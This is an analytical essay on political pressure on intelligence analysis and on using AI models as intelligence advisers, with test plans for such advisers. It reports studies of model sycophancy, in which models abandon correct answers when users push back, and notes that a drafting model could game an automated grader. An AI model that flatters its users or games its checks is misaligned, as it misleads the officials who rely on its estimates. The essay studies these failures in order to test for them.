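On February 20, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports from the past decade. The agency said the reports did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them, and an internal review led by Deputy Director Michael Ellis agreed with the board. The Federalist (2026) reported that 300 reports were audited, of which the CIA withdrew 17 and revised two, and noted that nobody had explained how the board chose the 300.

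The agency released redacted versions of three of the reports, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. The contraceptives report dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term. According to *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026), former officials who read the three reports found no sign of bias or poor tradecraft and thought they simply reflected the priorities of earlier administrations. Stabile, a critic of the retractions, also notes that the board's members include political allies of the president.

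Correcting a flawed report is legitimate, and a government may reasonably ask why its analysts spent time on a subject. But a report on an unimportant subject is not necessarily biased. To show bias, the CIA would need to identify the sentences that the evidence did not support. Its announcement identified none, so outsiders cannot check the charge against the 16 reports that remain secret.

### What the safeguards achieved

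The written rules hardly changed in this period. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* notes that senior officials lost their posts and clearances even though the related laws did not change. The independence standard in ICD 203 gave the council's analysts grounds to keep their conclusion, but it did not protect their leaders' jobs. The CIA then cited the same standard when it withdrew the 19 reports.

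Curlee calls the ombuds "a complaint box held by the perpetrator" because the ombuds works inside the office of the director, who may be the source of the pressure that analysts report.

Members of Congress could ask questions and publicize their objections. Rep. Joaquin Castro had joined a call for Gabbard to release the Venezuela assessments, according to his office's *Congressman Castro Statement on Director Gabbard's Firing of Top Two Officials* (2025). The memo became public through a freedom of information request. The Senate committee's leaders split by party over the CIA's retractions. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman, welcomed them (CNN, 2026). Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman, objected that intelligence professionals should make such judgments (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026).

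Fewer people are left to raise objections. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reports that the council lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, and that ODNI shrank to just over half its January 2025 size. Bill Pulte, then the acting director, said the cuts removed redundant staff and made the services more efficient, and some former officials agree that the office had grown too large. That may be true of the office as a whole, but it doesn't explain why the council needed fewer experts on Russia and China.

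Curlee, who worked in the White House in early 2025 and is now a strong critic of the administration, wants Congress to put the tradecraft standards into law. A director who recalled a report would have to give a written reason to the intelligence committees and preserve any dissents. The ombuds would report directly to those committees. Such rules would make a government's interventions easier to see, though they would not stop a determined government.

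### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. Developers show raters two answers to the same question and ask which is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Raters sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with them. Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. In a common form of this training, the theoretical end point is

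new odds of agreeing = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users half the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which is odds of 55 to 45. With a typical β of 0.1, the model's odds of agreeing rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it agrees with mistaken users 88% of the time. Real training usually stops before this point and also rewards accuracy, so the example only shows how a small preference can grow.

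Human approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. When the models had learned from examples of good answers but had not yet been trained on preferences, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterward. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

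However, larger models trained on preferences had written many of those examples, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly. In all three model families, the preferred answers in the training data also tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones. A supplier that tells an agency it has fixed its preference training may therefore not have removed the problem.

### How far models give way

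Older tests found that models often gave way to users' objections. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, reported sycophancy in 57% of mathematics cases when the user objected after the model's answer and 62% when the objection came first. These figures count answers that changed from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so they don't show how much accuracy the models lost.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a more careful test on 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave each model 240 short moral cases, then replayed the conversation with and without one added line from the user. The difference between the two replays measures how much that line changed the answers. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, four of the models switched to the opposite verdict with the line added.

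| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer without giving another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not change its position. Across the models, the tendency to give way to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to the tendency to give way to a challenge, so a single sycophancy score can mislead a buyer. A minister's office may both state its opinion and challenge the advice it receives, so the agency has to test for each.

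Models changed their verdicts most often when they were already unsure. On the ten cases where Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to undecided, the opposing opinion raised its switching rate by 92 percentage points. Intelligence questions are often similarly uncertain. But the opinion also raised the rate by 17.5 points on cases where the model had given the same verdict all 21 times.

Moral cases have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems. When a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave way without showing new work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. An evaluator who counted only changed answers would have treated Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's concessions as the same fault. Most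 of the models ran without extended reasoning, and the companies have since released newer models.

Sycophancy makes a model's agreement less informative. Suppose a minister's views are right 70% of the time. If an adviser agrees with 90% of the right views and 20% of the wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance that the minister is right from 70% to 91%. A second adviser, which the minister will enjoy more, agrees with 95% of the right views and 80% of the wrong ones. Its agreement raises the chance only to 73%.

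### Which remedies work

The most practical remedy is to leave the user's preferred answer out of the prompt. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections that named an answer with otherwise identical ones that did not. Naming the answer made small open models adopt it 14 to 50 percentage points more often, depending on the model and task. The paper also cites research showing that it matters whether a user asks a question or makes an assertion. "Is this an exercise?" is therefore safer than "I think this is an exercise", though the question still mentions only one explanation.

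Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy and pushed three models away from it while the models answered. Sycophancy scores fell by 5 to 11 points on a 100-point scale, with little loss of coherence. But they used only 20 prompts, and the fall was clearly larger than chance would explain in only one model. An agency that rents a closed model cannot make this adjustment itself.

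Asking a model to write out its work has mixed effects. Huang and Zhang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 conversations in which it seemed to have already answered an arithmetic problem. When the earlier answer was correct and included every step, pressure made the model abandon it only 4 to 6 percentage points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when the answer gave just the result. But when the steps contained a planted error, including them also made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer after a user disputed it. The benefit for correct answers was not clear on a fresh set of problems.

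A remedy should stop the model from changing its estimate because the recipient is displeased, but still let it respond to evidence. If a minister's aide points out that a satellite image shows the wrong town, the estimate has to change.

### Analysts and models compared

An AI adviser is in some respects easier to protect from a recipient's influence than a human analyst. It has no career to lose, and nobody can frighten it by dismissing its colleagues. If the minister's opinion has reached it, its operators can delete that opinion from the input and start again, which is impossible with an analyst who has already heard it.

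But anyone who controls an AI adviser's instructions can influence far more work at once than someone who pressures a single analyst. If a superior persuades the most worried of the five border analysts to lower an estimate from 45% to 15%, the team's average falls from 27.5% to 21.5%. The other four estimates don't change, so the minister can still see some of the disagreement in the range. If someone adds a line to the AI adviser's standing instructions that lowers every estimate by 10 points, the estimates from all its sessions fall together and no outlying view remains. Whoever chooses its sources can do the same by leaving out a newspaper or a category of reports.

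People who receive an improper order can also object to it. Kent's emails became public after officials passed them around, apparently out of concern. If Kent's request for "basic common sense" had gone into a model's standing instructions instead, it could have shaped every later assessment without any analyst reading it.

### Dependence on a supplier

The company that supplies a model can also change or restrict it, and a government can pressure the company. A dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, shows both risks. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation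 of Anthropic* (2026). The talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also argued that the government was punishing the company for its views on AI safety.

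The courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic as "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

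Nobody in this dispute accused Claude of slanting an assessment, but the dispute matters here because an agency could lose its AI adviser within months, either because the supplier refuses a use or because the government bans the supplier. After the ruling, lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A supplier that fears losing government contracts could also make its model more agreeable to officials without being asked, much as an analyst might soften a draft.

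An agency should keep its evidence tables, instructions and test questions in its own systems, and have a second supplier's model ready to use. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or its built-in instructions. A second supplier protects against an interruption, but not against a government that puts the same pressure on every company.

### Rules for an AI adviser

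The analyst should tell the drafting model what the minister has to decide and by when, but not what the minister hopes to hear. If the minister's office writes "Confirm that this is only an exercise. The cabinet meets on Thursday", the analyst can change it to "How likely are an exercise, coercion and an attack within 60 days? The cabinet decides on Thursday whether to evacuate the embassy." This meets Gates's demand for relevance while keeping the distance Kent wanted. The analyst also has to remove the minister's speeches from the file, unless they are evidence of how the other country might react, and turn off the model's memory of earlier conversations.

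The same separation applies when someone objects to the draft. A new fact goes into the evidence table with a source and a rating, and the model makes a fresh estimate from the table. An objection without a new fact goes into the log and doesn't change the estimate. In the Venezuela case, the interviews with migrants would have gone into the table and the appeal to common sense into the log.

An AI advisory system should keep a log of every standing instruction, its sources, the model version and each human edit, with a name, time and reason. Nobody who can change the instructions should be able to delete entries. An ombuds or inspector outside the chain of command of anyone who can change them should be able to read the log and rerun old questions under the old and new instructions. If a change in wording lowers most estimates of one government's hostility, the person who made the change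 should have to explain why. Logging can't prevent a bad instruction, and it is useless if the inspector depends on the person who wrote that instruction.

The analyst can check whether a preference still influences the draft by asking the question under opposed framings. The analyst tells ten fresh sessions that the minister expects an exercise, ten that the minister expects an attack, and ten nothing about the minister's view. Suppose the three groups' average estimates of the chance of an attack are 18%, 41% and 28%, respectively. The analyst uses the 28%, but the 23-point gap between the first two suggests that hints elsewhere in the file may have moved that figure too. The analyst should also ask for the chance that no attack will happen, because Huang and Zhang found that pressure can push models toward answering "no" whichever way the question is phrased.

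Finally, a dissent should reach the minister in the dissenter's own words, as the FBI's did, so that a minister who ignores it can't later say that nobody raised it. The software should copy the text into the assessment without letting a model summarize it or a manager soften it. A limit of about 100 words would keep the dissent readable, and only its author should be able to shorten or withdraw it. For the most serious judgments, such as whether a war is likely, the agency should also send a copy to the legislature's intelligence committee.

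## Testing an AI adviser before and during use

For years, US intelligence services taught techniques that sounded sensible, but hardly anyone checked whether they worked. Separate sessions, recalculated tables and logged objections also sound like sensible ways to protect the estimate in the border case. An agency has less excuse for not testing these AI safeguards, because software is much cheaper to test than people.

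### What the services knew about their own techniques

Heuer noted in 2009 that no part of the US intelligence community had the mandate or the money to test structured techniques systematically. Five years later, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods. They found no agency that routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether the analysis got better.

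*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes these interviews and a trial review of 63 intelligence papers.

| Sample | Papers | Papers that used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 | 20 | 8 |

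Overall, 29% of the papers used a technique, most often alternative scenarios. The share across all intelligence products was probably lower, because the CIA and council samples were all longer papers, where analysts are most likely to use a technique.

Papers that used a technique considered a wider range of outcomes. The others mostly predicted that current trends would continue and did not question the assumptions behind that prediction. Few papers of either kind consistently described how reliable their sources were. Most of the scenario papers in the third sample did not explain where their scenarios came from, and some listed warning signs too vague to observe.

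This is weak evidence that the techniques improve analysis. A paper built around alternative scenarios contains alternatives by definition. The reviewers could see which papers used a technique, and analysts who chose one may have had more time or a broader question. Nobody checked whether the judgments proved correct.

Artner and colleagues presented the review as a demonstration and proposed larger reviews, a survey of analysts, and a comparison of technique use with the quality scores that agencies already record. They also wanted controlled experiments in which some groups of analysts use a technique and others do not. To measure accuracy, they suggested returning to questions whose answers had since become known, such as the properties of a secret weapon later used in battle. The services did not fund a continuation.

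In the survey in which a third of analysts never used the techniques, Coulthart found that use was related to training and, more weakly, to belief in the techniques' value. Time pressure made no detectable difference, although many people told RAND that the techniques were too slow for short deadlines. Training can therefore spread a technique whether or not the technique works.

Coulthart's review of 12 techniques found moderate to strong evidence only for devil's advocacy, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and brainstorming. The main instruction in ACH is to look for evidence against a hypothesis, but the review found that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more. It also found that people were less creative when they brainstormed face to face, as teams normally do. An experiment with 21 graduate students supported both findings.

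In a 2023 article, a psychologist found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and urged intelligence services to take experiments seriously. In a separate article that year, a former CIA analyst was more interested in how the techniques help people reach new insights, which practitioners value and researchers have seldom measured. The two disagree partly about what the techniques are for. Scored forecasts can show whether a technique improves accuracy, but testing for insight first requires a definition, such as whether the technique added a hypothesis that later evidence supported. An agency should decide whether it wants accuracy or insight from an AI adviser before it sees any results, because otherwise it can call almost any outcome a success.

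### Overcorrection and noise

An untested technique can also do harm. Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that most biases have an opposite, and that correcting one can cause the other. Analysts who hear only warnings about overconfidence may become underconfident, as the Canadian forecasters were. Trainers need to measure both errors to know when to stop correcting for one.

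Similarly, a language model warned against agreeing with the user may start rejecting corrections that are right.

Their other argument is that splitting a judgment into parts can add noise. Many techniques do this on the assumption that it makes the judgment more reliable, but each part has its own error. Suppose the border analyst estimates the probability of each of three reports under two hypotheses, attack and no attack, making six estimates in all. If each is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.35, and the errors are independent, the resulting odds are typically off by a factor of 2.1. An estimate of 27.5% could then easily have come out at 15% or 44%.

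That objection to ACH applies equally to the table of probabilities recommended for the border case. If analysts' direct estimates vary less than those they make with the table, the table is adding noise. An agency can test this by having several analysts, or several fresh sessions of a model, work from the same file with and without the table, then comparing the spread. It still has to check accuracy, because estimates can be consistent and wrong.

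Mandel and Tetlock explain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that such checks are rare because endorsement by respected insiders took the place of testing. The insiders endorsed the techniques because they seemed like common sense.

### A test plan

The CIA's director wants the agency to take "smart risks" with AI and "course correct", as DiMolfetta reports. That is reasonable, but the agency can correct only the errors it finds. Six tests would cover most of the failures described so far:

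| Test | What the agency does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| With and without a technique | Runs the same questions and evidence both ways | Difference in Brier score |
| Planted anchors | Adds a high number, a low number or none to the same file | How far the estimates move |
| False majority | Shows the model colleagues who agree on a wrong answer and, in other runs, on the right one | How often the model switches in each case |
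| Opposed framings | Tells the model that the minister expects an attack, expects an exercise, or nothing | The gap between the estimates |
| Blind grading | Has people grade drafts without knowing who or what wrote them | Compliance with ICD 203 |
| Live forecasts | Records probabilities before the events and scores them afterward | Accuracy and calibration |

A test that compares an AI adviser with and without a technique needs a third version, in which the adviser gets an equally long but general instruction such as "check your work carefully". Otherwise, any improvement may be due to the extra computing time and not the technique, a possibility that HypoArena did not rule out.

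The anchoring test should include some numbers that deserve weight, such as an estimate from a colleague who has read a report the model hasn't. An adviser that ignores every number would pass a test with only random anchors, but it would also ignore useful evidence.

For the same reason, the majority has to be right in some runs. Suppose adviser A switches to a wrong majority 10% of the time and to a right one 15% of the time, while adviser B switches to a wrong majority 30% of the time and to a right one 90% of the time. If the majority is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, and the adviser's own answer is right in the other 20, A ends up right 30 times and B 86 times, even though A switches to a wrong majority less often. B would still be a poor dissenter unless the software saved its first answer before showing it the majority's.

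The agency should test the whole system, including its instructions, search tools and document store, since any of these can change its answers. It also has to test the people who use the system. One way is to assign incoming questions at random, so that analysts answer half of them with the AI adviser and half without. If the adviser is accurate on its own but the analysts' final estimates don't improve, the problem is in how they use it.

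At first the adviser should run in the background, recording estimates that no analyst or minister sees. This takes few resources and lets the agency assess the estimates before anyone depends on the system.

### Why old cases mislead

Past crises are convenient for testing an adviser because the outcomes are known, but a language model may have read about those outcomes during training. If a recent model is asked in December 2026 how likely Russia was to invade Ukraine in February 2022, its answer is weak evidence of how well it would have forecast the invasion. Telling the model to ignore what happened later doesn't solve the problem, since people can't reliably do that either.

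Access to even some of the answers distorts a model's score. Suppose a model would score 0.20 without access to any answers, but it has had access to the answers to 30% of the test questions and scores 0.01 on those. Its overall score is 0.143 instead of 0.20, which makes it look much better than it is.

Recognition also distorts comparisons between techniques. A technique that improves the score by 0.02 on unfamiliar questions would show a gain of only 0.014 here, because it can't improve the score on the familiar ones. An instruction to recall similar past cases could instead appear more useful than it is, by prompting the model to remember the answer.

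Testing an AI adviser on past events requires keeping the outcomes from it. Choosing events from after the model's training data ends helps, but a search tool can still find later articles, so the agency has to limit the adviser to documents as they stood on the forecast date. The person who assembles the file can also reveal the outcome by including the one obscure report that turned out to matter. Changing the names of countries hides some outcomes, but a well-known crisis may be recognizable without them, and the change may remove useful information.

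Old cases are more useful for testing whether planted anchors or opposed framings change the model's answers, because the agency compares those answers with one another instead of with the outcome. Even in these tests, if the model has memorized the outcome, its answers will shift less than they would on a new question. Testing accuracy still requires forecasts made before the event.

### How many questions a test needs

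Suppose an agency wants to know whether a technique improves its adviser's Brier score by 0.02, for example from 0.20 to 0.18. That would be close to the largest gain from the forecasting course in the US tournament. The agency runs every question with and without the technique and subtracts one score from the other. The number of questions it needs is roughly

questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

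The standard deviation describes how much the paired differences vary from question to question. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the technique has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the result is (2.80 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 441, or about 440 questions. Smaller effects need many more:

| Difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
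|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |

The agency needs far fewer questions if it tests the adviser on the same ones with and without the technique. If it used a different set for each condition, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, it would need about 4,900 questions in total.

Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones, because ten forecasts about one war may all turn out wrong for the same reason. If questions come in groups of five and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the agency needs about 970 questions instead of 440. Repeating each question in fresh sessions and averaging the answers reduces the noise from the model, but it does not increase the number of events tested.

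Testing many techniques at once makes false positives more likely. If an agency ran independent tests of 12 techniques that had no effect, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would appear to help or harm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by 12, which raises the number of questions needed to about 770. It is usually better to choose the two or three most promising techniques and test those properly.

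The Canadian unit produced about 250 scorable forecasts a year, so it would need 21 months to produce 440. An AI adviser can answer 440 questions in an afternoon, but the agency still has to wait for the outcomes before it can score the answers. It can get some scores sooner by adding questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a government will announce new maneuvers by the end of the month. Performance on these questions may not carry over to questions about a regime's long-term intentions, so the agency should report short-term and long-term results separately.

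Testing matters most when the supplier replaces the model. The agency can rerun its tests with planted anchors, false majorities and opposed framings within a day, but it can't measure forecasting accuracy that fast, so it should keep the old model running alongside the new one on live questions for as long as the contract allows. It should also keep its test questions private so they don't end up in a future model's training data.

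Testers also need large samples to detect rare failures. If they find no invented sources in 100 drafts, the true rate could still be about 3%. A service that publishes 1,000 AI-assisted drafts a year could therefore publish up to 30 with an invented source.

### Grading drafts against ICD 203

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence unit poses the research question of how to verify that a model complies with ICD 203, but it does not offer a method. The unit notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that a model may make up its sources.

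Blind grading by people is the obvious first test. The agency removes names and formatting that would reveal the author, mixes AI drafts with human ones, and has two trained reviewers grade each draft separately. It then has to check how much more often the reviewers agree than they would by chance. If each reviewer passed 90% of drafts at random, they would agree 82% of the time, so actual agreement of 88% would be only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

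People can't grade every draft, so an agency will want a model to grade some of them. It can test this grader by planting faults in sound drafts, for example by deleting a source description, removing the alternative explanation or presenting an assumption as a reported fact. Suppose the grader catches 90% of faulty drafts and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, it will flag 90 faulty drafts and 180 sound ones. A flag is therefore a useful prompt for an editor to look again, but it doesn't show on its own that a draft is faulty.

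The model that grades an AI adviser's drafts should come from a different developer than the model that writes them, so that the two are less likely to share a blind spot. If the drafting model can revise its text until the grader passes it, it may learn to satisfy the grader without improving the analysis, so people should keep grading a random sample of finished drafts. An ordinary program can check that every cited document exists, but someone has to read the cited passage to see whether it supports the claim.

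Accuracy is one of the nine standards, and nobody can grade it on the day of publication. An agency that reports scores only for the other eight may produce analysis that is well presented but wrong.

### Proposals in the CIA's journal

CIA analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI's contributions, according to the deputy director's remarks in The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It*. Four articles in *Studies in Intelligence* discuss what tradecraft should look like as this work spreads.

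The most specific is *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in June. Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, argues that AI differs from earlier tools because it influences how analysts frame a problem, before they reach any conclusion. It may also push them toward mainstream interpretations and deprive junior analysts of the discussions with mentors through which they learn. Pfaff recommends that agencies:

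- mark what AI contributed and describe the prompts
- require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques
- use several models alongside human judgment
- train analysts to recognize AI's errors
- keep audit logs and review cases in which AI led to mistakes

Recording prompts and using several models are good ideas, and later testing depends on the logs. Agencies that follow the second recommendation will repeat the old mistake if they require the techniques without measuring their effect.

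Reviewing only mistakes can also mislead. Suppose AI contributed to 12 of 20 bad assessments. If AI contributed to 60% of all assessments, 12 is the expected number if it made no difference. Reviewers need a sample of good assessments for comparison. Pfaff also cites model outputs about the models' own inability to reason. These are poor evidence of what models can do, but the recommendations don't depend on them.

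The other three articles start from different concerns. Schlickenmaier proposes investments and policy changes around six forms of "software-defined intelligence", so that the services can keep up with their customers' demands. Edmondson wants tradecraft to take account of the habits that digital platforms reward. Martin's view of intelligence as delegation raises the question of whether the person who delegates can check the work. An agency could turn each concern into a measurement:

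| Author | Concern | What an agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Pfaff | AI makes analysts think alike | Spread and accuracy of analysts' separate estimates, with and without AI |
| Schlickenmaier | The services become obsolete | Time taken to answer a question at the same accuracy |
| Edmondson | Speed gradually weakens judgment | Analysts' accuracy on occasional questions they answer without AI |
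| Martin | Decision-makers rely on work they cannot do themselves | Share of claims that an analyst can trace to a source |

Schlickenmaier and Edmondson seem to disagree about speed, but a test could settle part of this. Schlickenmaier's case is stronger if analysts with AI forecast as well in an hour as they do in a week, and Edmondson's is stronger if their accuracy without AI declines over two years. An agency has to start measuring before AI tools are in wide use, because afterward it will have no baseline.

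### The rules in force

US rules require testing but leave much of its content open. ODNI's January 2025 AI directive requires agencies to audit their AI periodically and test it for unexpected changes in performance, as often as each agency considers necessary. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI's help and must be able to reject its findings. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

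Congress went further in December 2025. The amended law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*, requires testing standards in proportion to risk and requires every agency to track how well its AI performs. The common uses it lists are machine translation, object detection and object recognition. Testers can check these against known answers, which they can't do for a judgment about why a neighboring country has moved its troops. The law also states that its new testing provisions do not authorize officials to make a supplier alter a model to favor a viewpoint.

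On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and 120 days to set standard test methods. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows officials to classify the methods, so outside researchers may never be able to examine them. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would give testers the warning they need.

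The same memorandum rescinded a 2024 memorandum that ODNI's directive had used as the basis for its impact assessments and minimum risk practices. The directive itself requires audits and performance tests, so those requirements don't depend on the rescinded text. Agencies must now also get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay", which will be hard to combine with an accuracy test that takes months. They would satisfy both demands reasonably well by starting with low-stakes uses while the live forecasts accumulate.

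ISOO, the office that oversees the handling of classified information, has issued guidance on using such information with AI (ISOO, 2026). Anyone who builds test questions from classified reports will need it. A legislative provision summarized by ETO AGORA calls for the Director of National Intelligence to brief Congress on whether directives such as ICD 203 give analysts enough guidance on AI.

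The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so allied governments in Europe each have to set their own requirements for testing the systems their intelligence services use for those purposes.

An agency can write the tests into its contract without waiting for better rules. The US law already calls for guidelines on setting performance objectives and enforcing them with suppliers. The contract could require access to the old model for six months after each replacement, and let the agency cancel if the new model does clearly worse on live questions or its answers shift further toward planted anchors.
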